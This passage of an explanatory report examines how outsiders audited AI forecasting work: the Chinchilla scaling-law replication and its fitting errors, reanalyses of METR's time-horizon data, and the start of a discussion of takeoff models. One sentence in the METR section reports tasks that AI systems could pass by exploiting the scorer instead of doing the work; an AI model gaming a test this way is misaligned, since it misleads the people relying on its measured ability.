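N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and A and B determine their starting size.

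Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed compute budget C, a larger model must be trained on less data. To minimize loss, model size should grow in proportion to C<sup>a</sup>, where a = β/(α + β), and data in proportion to C<sup>1−a</sup>. If a is 0.5, a company with a hundred times more compute should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

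Models of effective compute estimate how much a better algorithm helps by calculating how much more compute the old one would have needed to reach the same loss. This requires a fitted curve, like this one, that links loss to compute.

An earlier scaling law, from 2020, recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data, which corresponds to an a of 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that size and data should grow about equally. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens,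 and scored 67.6% on a broad exam-style test where Gopher scored 60%. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb across the industry.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways:

| Method | How it works | Estimate of a | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | Find which model size has the lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Parabolas | Train models of many sizes on each of nine fixed budgets, fit a parabola to the losses for each budget and take its lowest point | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
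| Direct fit | Fit the whole formula to the final losses | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes its three results as comparable. But the interval for the direct fit is only 0.001 wide and doesn't overlap with either of the others.

### Recovering the data

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) set out to repeat the direct fit. The original Chinchilla paper includes a scatter plot with one circle per training run, placed by training compute and model size and coloured by loss. The plot is a vector graphic, so its file stores each circle's exact coordinates and colour rather than only pixels.

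The replicators converted the PDF to SVG, a text-based graphics format, and wrote a program to read the position and colour of every circle. They used the axis labels to turn positions into FLOP and parameters, and the colour bar to turn colours into losses. The number of tokens (D) follows from the FLOP (C) and the number of parameters (N), since C ≈ 6ND. The colour bar has only 256 shades, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01.

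Five of the 245 points had losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar budgets. All five came from runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the replicators left them out of the main fit. They then followed the original fitting method as closely as they could. They minimised the same measure of error (the Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight) from a grid of 4,500 starting points, and refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples to measure the uncertainty.

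Their standard error for a was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the published width. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the published one would need about 50² = 2,500 times as much data. That is 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. (The replication prints this sum as 240 × 2,116, which is really about 508,000. The two numbers come from rounding the interval's width differently, and either one makes the point.)

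### Rounding and early stopping

The first version of the replication showed that the published formula fitted the recovered data badly, but didn't explain why. The explanation came later, partly from the original paper's source files and partly from Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors.

One cause was rounding. The paper reports β as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gives 0.2849. This small difference matters because D is so large. For 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too big, since (10<sup>11</sup>)<sup>0.0049</sup> ≈ 1.13. This adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss, four times the error from reading colours off the chart.

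The other cause was the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the five coefficients step by step until further steps hardly reduce the error. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their data points when they should have added it up. Averaging over some 400 points made each improvement about 400 times smaller, so the routine stopped before it reached the best fit. It also stopped early each time they refitted resampled data to calculate the intervals. The coefficients barely moved from their starting values, so the results were almost identical and the intervals were far too narrow.

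This formula is especially prone to the problem. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar formula on made-up data with no noise. The error rose steeply when the exponents changed but hardly moved when A or B did, and the steepest direction was about 350 billion times as steep as the flattest. Once an optimiser gets the exponents nearly right, the error barely falls any further, so the optimiser can stop before the other parameters are accurate.

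Most of the poor fit came from rounding the coefficients. The printed coefficients had a log likelihood (a standard measure of fit where higher is better) of 562, compared with 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the new fit. But stopping the optimizer early distorted the formula's recommendations more than rounding did.

### What the error changed

The coefficients are enough to work out the best model for Gopher's budget of C = 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The best size is N = G(C/6)<sup>a</sup>, where G = (αA/(βB))<sup>1/(α+β)</sup>, and the number of tokens is C/(6N).

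| | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.513 |
| Best size for Gopher's budget | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
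| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

The refit is very close to the Chinchilla model that DeepMind built, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. The faulty fit therefore did not harm Chinchilla, whose size was at the top of the range the three methods suggested.

The gap widens with scale. At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the unrounded original coefficients imply an optimum of about 420 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, while the refit implies about a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. Even the refit is imprecise at this scale, where Besiroglu and colleagues found it consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

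For forecasting, the more important change is how fast loss falls as compute grows. When a developer divides compute optimally, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C<sup>−αβ/(α+β)</sup>. Halving it takes about 88 times as much compute with the original unrounded coefficients and about 49 times with the refit. A modeller who used the original formula would therefore have underestimated the benefit of extra compute and set the lowest achievable loss too low.

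In their summary for Epoch AI, Besiroglu and colleagues list several uses of the formula, including work on the running costs of models and the carbon footprint of training, a popular essay on whether developers would run out of data, and Epoch's own upper bound on the compute needed to train an AI that could replace human researchers. They say that many such results may need revising, but give no revised figures. Hoffmann and colleagues have not revised their preprint since March 2022, so anybody who copies the formula from it still gets the old coefficients.

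### The audit of the audit

Derek Jones soon repeated the extraction from the raw PDF. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a post on his blog Shape of Code, he explains that his compute values matched the replication's to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10%. The size axis has labels but no tick marks, so the replicators had estimated where the middle of each label was. Jones instead used a dashed line next to the 40-billion label and concluded that the replicators had misplaced the other labels.

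Besiroglu replied that the line was really at about 39.5 or 39.6 billion. Jones checked it against the chart's other panel and got 39.554 billion. He acknowledges this in his revised post, but still presents the replication's axis as mistaken and refits the formula with a corrected axis.

The numbers in Jones's post seem to support the replicators. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold step covers the same distance. The replicators placed 100 billion, 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million at even intervals of 97.4 units, which puts the dashed line at 39.55 billion, the same value Jones found in the other panel. His correction widens the intervals to 98.6 units, which puts the line at exactly 40 billion. The replicators' one clear mistake was to list the line as exactly 40 billion among their reference points.

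The result hardly changes whoever is right. With Jones's axis, α falls from 0.35 to 0.33 and β stays at 0.37. The exponent *a* is then about 0.53, which is within one standard error of the replication's 0.51 and still well above the original 0.46.

In the replication's appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back in and report that a stays at 0.512. But the exponents they print for that fit, 0.345 and 0.452, imply that a is 0.567 (0.452/(0.345 + 0.452)). Czech and colleagues got values between 0.557 and 0.567 when they fitted 217 of the recovered points with several measures of error. So the evidence that a is above 0.5 is fairly good, but the second decimal place of a depends on the analyst's choice of points and error measure, and the standard error of 0.018 doesn't account for that choice.

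### Miscounted parameters and lopsided curves

The original paper is also unclear about the size of each model, which is one of the inputs to the fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 Chinchilla models from their published designs. The results of a standard formula differed from the reported sizes for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Changing a 4 to a 5 in the part of the formula that counts attention parameters made 44 of the 50 match.

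They then used the replication's code to refit the law with each version of the sizes. The coefficients didn't change meaningfully, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

They also deliberately distorted the model sizes to see how large an error it would take to undermine the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes A but not the exponents. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model does more damage because it changes a small model's size by a much larger proportion than a large one's. When the distortion went from subtracting about 40 million parameters to adding about 40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at the replication's value, that lowers a from about 0.65 to 0.43. Forty million is an extreme error when the smallest model has 42 million parameters, but researchers do make errors of this type. One of the main reasons the 2020 law and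 Chinchilla gave different results is that they differed in whether they counted the parameters that store a model's vocabulary.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can rely on Chinchilla. Their tests support this for errors in model size, but their refits take the recovered losses and the shape of the formula from earlier work without testing either.

The replication had treated the parabola method as a check on the direct fit, but the parabola method is also biased. Czech and colleagues applied it to noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla formula and got the wrong answer. When α and β differ, the curve of loss against model size is lopsided, so the lowest point of a symmetrical parabola fitted to it is slightly off. Every predicted size is wrong by the same percentage whatever the budget, so the exponent is still correct. For Chinchilla's coefficients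 the error is minor, at most about 5% in the predicted number of tokens.

Errors are larger when the tested model sizes are not centred on the true best size. If their centre drifts further from the best size as compute budgets grow, the estimated exponent is also wrong. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this drift in published charts from DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

To estimate the cost, they recovered data from a chart in Meta's Llama 3 paper, using the replication's SVG method. Their parabola fit gave a data exponent of 0.5368, close to Meta's published 0.537, which is good evidence that the recovery worked. Compared with a direct fit, the parabola method recommended about 60% too many tokens for the largest Llama 3 model. This would waste only 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million (90% interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million), because loss changes slowly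 near the best size. The estimate assumes the direct fit is correct, so it measures the cost of a disagreement between two methods. Forecasters extrapolate from the coefficients, so an error can matter to them even when it makes little difference to a company choosing a model's size.

### Missing details in other papers

Epoch's researchers could find the Chinchilla error because Hoffmann and colleagues had described their fitting procedure in detail and happened to publish a vector graphic. Many papers on scaling laws give outsiders less to work with. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 of them:

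| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| A description of how the authors trained the models | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| A description of how they fitted the curve | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Measured scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen papers don't explain how their authors counted parameters or FLOP, and a count that is off by a constant can change the fitted exponent. When Li and colleagues tried to fit the form of the 2020 law, they kept getting the absurd result that the best amount of training data is a single data point. They suspect this is partly because the 2020 paper leaves out so much of its procedure.

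Li and colleagues also varied the fitting procedure on the recovered Chinchilla data. Starting the optimiser from the original paper's coefficients reproduced the original law almost exactly, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. An auditor who starts from the published coefficients may therefore confirm them by accident. Li and colleagues propose a checklist of what authors should report, covering the equation, the training runs, the data collection and the fitting procedure, including the starting values.

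### The limits of a recovered chart

Refitting data taken from a chart can show that a published formula doesn't fit the published points and that a better fit exists. But no refit can expose faults in the training runs themselves. If DeepMind had chosen poor training settings for its small models, for example, their losses would be too high on the chart, and every refit would use those same losses. Li and colleagues found that fits to their own models changed dramatically with the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step.

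Hoffmann and colleagues report training over 400 models, but the replicators recovered 245 points from the chart. Their statistical tests assume that these points are roughly a random sample of the full data, an assumption that nobody outside DeepMind can check.

The replicators also couldn't tell from the chart why the original fit was wrong. They could tell that the intervals were impossible, but several mistakes might have produced them, and only Borgeaud's account identified the averaged error as the cause. An outsider with the original data and fitting code could have found it by running the optimiser for longer.

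## Reanalysing METR's time-horizon data

METR publishes its original data and fitting code, neither of which outsiders had for Chinchilla. Anyone can download the result of each AI attempt at a METR task, along with a human time for the task, and recalculate the time horizons. Several people have done so, and they mostly agree on how fast horizons have grown but disagree much more about how long any one AI's horizon is.

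### From passes and fails to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

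For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work while being timed and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. These professionals are new to the material, and someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have no usable human time. For those, METR uses an expert's estimate.

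Each AI attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve for each AI separately:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the predicted chance that the AI passes it. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The same formula can be written p = 1/(1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>). Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)<sup>β</sup> = 1/4, and therefore

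80% horizon = h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

Two AIs with the same 50% horizon can have very different 80% horizons:

| | Slope β = 1 | Slope β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Chance of passing a one-minute task | 99.6% | 93.9% |
| Chance of passing a 16-hour task | 20% | 33% |

The fitting routine searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. METR bootstraps the intervals by resampling families, then tasks within them, then attempts.

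### A penalty on steep curves

Until March 3, 2026, the code did something slightly different. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, describes the mistake in a note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Instead of maximising the likelihood alone, the routine maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β<sup>2</sup>, with C = 10

The second term is a regularisation penalty, which statisticians often add to stop a model with many coefficients from fitting noise. METR's curve has only two coefficients, and Barry sees little justification for pulling its slope towards zero. The penalty made every curve a little too flat.

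If the penalty makes the fitted curve too flat, it overestimates the horizons of strong AIs and underestimates those of weak ones, because the curve still has to match the success rates where most of the data lie. For a strong AI, most tasks are shorter than its horizon. Suppose it passes 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its curve drops to 50% at 4 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.9, the curve reaches 50% at 4.7 hours, which is 17% longer. For a weak AI, most tasks are longer than its horizon. If it passes 20% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 15 minutes with a slope of 1 and about 13 minutes with a slope of 0.9.

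The mistake therefore overstated the time horizons of recent AIs and slightly exaggerated the growth from earlier ones. METR fixed it by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too small to matter. The 50% horizons of recent AIs fell by up to 20%. The 50% horizons of earlier AIs changed less, though their 80% horizons changed more.

This correction is small relative to the trend. Time horizons grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, which is about 7.7 doublings. Cutting the 12-hour figure by 20% removes only a third of a doubling.

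METR's public record of the correction does not identify who found the mistake, so readers cannot tell whether an outside audit or METR's own checks caught it. Finding it required comparing the fitted quantity with the one METR had described, and rerunning the public code would not have exposed it.

### How far other reasonable choices move the result

After finding one mistake, Barry looked for others and tested alternative choices that METR could just as reasonably have made. Most of his examples use Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Few tasks were hard enough to show where it starts to fail, so its result depends more on the method than any other AI's does. Some of the figures below are calculated from the percentage changes he gives.

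| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Use one slope for all AIs | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Use only the private tasks | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
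| Use only the private tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The surprising result in the second row, where giving the AI extra passes shortens its horizon by three hours, comes from the shape of the curve. A steep logistic curve implies that an AI will almost never fail a trivial task, but AIs sometimes do. The routine flattens the whole curve to fit those few failures, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. Barry tried about ten other curves, including some with no fixed shape. The resulting horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%, and those for most other AIs varied less.

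Data can partly settle which curve is best. Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted each version to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the missing results. The version with a single slope for all AIs predicted best, and its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 30% below the official figure.

The private-task test checks whether results might depend on an AI having seen the tasks in training. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, with a request not to train on them. For most AIs, leaving those out changes the 50% horizon by 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, largely because of RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, it passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, while its predecessor passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no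 sign of memorisation. He suspects that the AI is very good at this type of optimisation problem. That is plausible, but a handful of tasks still account for almost five hours of its 50% horizon.

Barry is least sure about the human times. He estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, because the error helped put them among the longest. This inflates the 50% horizon of an AI near the top of the range.

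To estimate by how much, he used a technique called SIMEX. He added extra noise to the human times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to find what it would be with no noise. This reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, though he cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A cruder test, which capped every task at eight hours, reduced the horizons of recent AIs by only 10% to 15%.

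Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally stay inside METR's intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method. Both conclusions hold up, but the intervals are extremely wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and does not take the central figure literally, even though she works at METR. The 5 hours 20 minutes in the last row is only just inside this interval. With two of the alternative curves, the same pair of changes gives 5 hours 13 minutes and 5 hours 9 minutes, which are just outside it. Almost every adjustment Barry tried lowers the 50% horizon, so the true value is more likely to be in the lower part of the interval than a reader would infer from the interval alone.

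### Changing the tasks

METR ran a large test of how the choice of tasks affects its time-horizon estimates when it moved to version 1.1 early in 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also replaced the software that runs the tests, but this change made little difference according to its own comparison.

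| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Older AIs' estimated time horizons fell and newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. This shift was far larger than the one caused by the regularisation mistake, although it did not result from an error. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it has no rigid rule for selecting them.

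Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty in the results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, one fewer than in the old version. The times for the other 26 are estimated, so the part of the scale that matters most for the newest AIs relies mainly on estimates of how long people would take.

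The doubling time depends on the starting year even more than on the version. It is about 196 days in both versions when measured from 2019, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest AIs. It is roughly half that when measured from 2024.

### One past and four futures

The most ambitious outside reanalysis is Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), which rebuilt the calculation with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. METR's curve gives every task of the same length the same difficulty. In Moss's model, difficulty rises with the time humans take, but each task can be harder or easier than its length would imply. These deviations were large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as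 a typical task 4.7 times longer.

Moss then fitted four growth curves to AI ability over time. One was a straight line on METR's logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. Two could bend upwards, and the fourth levelled off. All four matched the existing results about equally well, and their forecasts for the 50% horizon were far apart:

| Growth curve | One month of work | 125 years of work |
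|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

These are average dates, and their 95% intervals are between 14 months and just over four years wide. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, like the superexponential one in the AI 2027 timelines model. The estimated date hardly moved from his starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about when the curve becomes infinite.

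A METR researcher replied that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that exponential growth or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss had used only version 1.1, which starts in 2023. His updated post adds GPT-5.2 to the main analysis and, in an appendix, fits all the data from both versions. The four curves still score almost the same. Including the older AIs mainly adds a kink that no single smooth curve fits well.

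METR defends the exponential on its results page because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite on a fixed date. That is evidence against one shape of acceleration over one period, but it does not rule out the milder bends that Moss tested. titotal had reached a similar conclusion from 11 points on a chart, and Moss reached it using the result of every task. Finer detail about each AI therefore does not seem to help much, though a few more years of measurements probably would.

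The analyses agree on the recent doubling time. Moss's exponential version gives 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), and METR's 131 days is also 4.3 months. This agreement also shows that a second fit is a limited check. Moss published in February 2026, while the penalty was still in METR's code, and his post does not mention it. His model differed from METR's in so many ways that a 20% gap would hardly have stood out.

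### The quarrel over 80%

Moss's other main claim was that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. An 80% success rate can refer either to a task of typical difficulty or to the average across tasks of the same length. Suppose an AI passes an easy one-hour task 97% of the time, a typical one 80% of the time and a hard one 35% of the time. Its success rate averages 71% across the three, because the hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it. The average reaches 80% only on shorter tasks, so the second definition gives a shorter horizon.

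Moss calls these the typical and the marginal horizon, and argues that the marginal one matters in practice. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR had published a figure of 15 minutes, which Moss took to be roughly a typical horizon. The AI 2027 model started from METR's figure.

METR's staff agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one but said their method already comes close to it. They fit their curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, hard ones included, so the spread in difficulty flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon automatically. Moss accepted that he was wrong to call METR's figure typical. He still doubted that it was marginal, since METR never averages over difficulty explicitly. His updated post keeps the original claim in its title and summary.

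A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were ten times shorter. The statistician's best guess was that the gap came from how the two models treated human task times, which a column in the data file marks as measured or estimated. The statistician had handled the two kinds separately, but Moss had treated them alike, so his model counts an expert's bad estimate of a task's length as a real difference in difficulty. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap, and said he had used the data mostly as he found them.

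The evidence favours METR on this point. Local regression, one of the methods Barry tried, estimates the average success rate at each task length without assuming anything about how difficulty is distributed, so it comes very close to Moss's marginal definition. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, while Moss's marginal figure for the leading AIs of a few months earlier was about six minutes. Progress in those months cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

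The dispute matters more for estimates of what an AI can do today than for forecasts, because a shift in level moves every point on the trend by about the same amount. Moss writes in his summary that dates shift by no more than about a year. But for a time horizon of one month of work, his table shows a shift of about 11 months with the quadratic curve and 20 months with the exponential one.

### Where ten times longer is barely harder

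Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, questioned an assumption shared by METR and Moss, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. They refitted the results of 26 AIs with a flexible curve. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that half-hour tasks in METR's suite are hardly harder for AIs than two-minute ones.

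An AI whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. The flexible version beat the straight line on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the flexible version puts some of these AIs' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. The two versions give nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the finding barely changes estimates of current ability.

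They also found that an AI's repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. In 83% of the sets of attempts, the AI either passed every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Running an AI eight times on one task therefore adds much less information than running it once on eight tasks, which is another reason the shortage of long tasks is hard to make up for.

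Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that the line may not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the present range. A model that assumes a straight line will not show a new flat or steep stretch there, and forecasts of horizons of months or years depend on that part of the line.

### Uncertain human times and a sturdy trend

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in human completion times affects the final results, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

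An error that doubles every human time estimate also doubles every horizon. This shifts the trend up on a logarithmic scale, but the number of doublings between two AIs stays the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the slope. If horizons appear to have grown from 1 minute to 1,000 minutes, but the times for long tasks alone are overestimated by a factor of two, the real growth is nine doublings instead of ten, and the doubling time is about 11% longer.

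ErnestScribbler also made an adjustment that Barry had listed but not attempted. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out the people who got stuck and gave up, so the recorded times may be too short. Including the failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. This increase is about as large as the reduction from Barry's correction for noise, so it is unclear whether METR's estimates are too high or too low overall.

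### What the public files leave out

The public data give one human time per task, without the individual attempts behind it. Moss therefore treated the times as exact and warned that his intervals were too narrow. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, and asked METR to help. If stronger professionals did, the recorded times understate how long the hard tasks take, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. METR could settle this by releasing anonymous times with some measure of each person's skill.

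The tasks are harder to audit. About 85% are private, because developers could train AIs on public tasks, which would make the scores mean little. An outsider can see that an AI failed a private task but not whether the instructions were confusing or the scoring program was broken.

Such faults are common enough to matter. For version 1.1, METR removed or revised 68 of its original 170 tasks (40%). In some cases it only updated the human time, but generally it made the change because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI could pass by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. METR's staff found these problems by looking at the tasks, and a reanalysis of passes and fails could not have found most of them. Outsiders also have to trust the staff's judgement when the staff review suspicious runs and change the scores.

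### The state of the measure in late 2026

By the spring of 2026, the 228 tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best AIs. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the new model's ability. METR judged it roughly in line with the trend, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Outsiders can refit a curve to published results, but they cannot check this kind of judgement.

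In a METR update on November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that AIs are quickly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research and that those abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the AIs did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

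Longer tasks should let METR measure the newest AIs again, but getting people to complete them under timed conditions will be harder. Open-ended tasks also need human graders, whose decisions outsiders cannot check from a file of passes and fails. Moss's results and those of Nguyen and Fithian concern the older suite, so somebody will have to check whether human time still tracks difficulty on the new one.

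## Rebuilding takeoff models and varying their assumptions

Outsiders could refit METR's trend because METR had published its results. Takeoff models describe a period that has barely begun, so there is little data to fit them to. People checking these models have mostly changed the inputs, built simpler versions, or tried to estimate the disputed parts from the few figures that AI companies make public.

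### A loop that can speed up or fade

These models share a feedback loop in which better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and their work improves the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. A common way to write it is

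dA/dt = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given level of ability takes half as much compute to reach. R is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is the return to extra effort, which falls below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is the effect of past progress on new discoveries. If φ is below 1, constant effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find.

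Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and the right-hand side grows as A<sup>φ+λ</sup>. Each doubling of A takes 2<sup>1−φ−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. Here are two cases in which φ is 0.2 and the first doubling takes six months:

| | No duplicated work (λ = 1) | Much duplicated work (λ = 0.6) |
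|---|---|---|
| φ + λ | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling | 13% shorter than the last | 15% longer than the last |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 35 months | 121 months |
| In the long run | Infinite after 46 months | Slower and slower growth |

Progress in the right-hand column fades but never stops, and a company can keep it going by adding chips and people.

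Modellers often combine the two exponents into r = λ/(1 − φ), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this simple case, progress accelerates if r is above 1. When efficiency and effort have both grown steadily, r is efficiency's logarithmic growth rate divided by effort's. If efficiency triples every year while effort grows 2.4-fold, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 1.25. If effort also triples, r is exactly 1. A fairly small disagreement about how fast research effort has been growing can therefore change whether modelled progress accelerates.

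### Davidson's model and its new date

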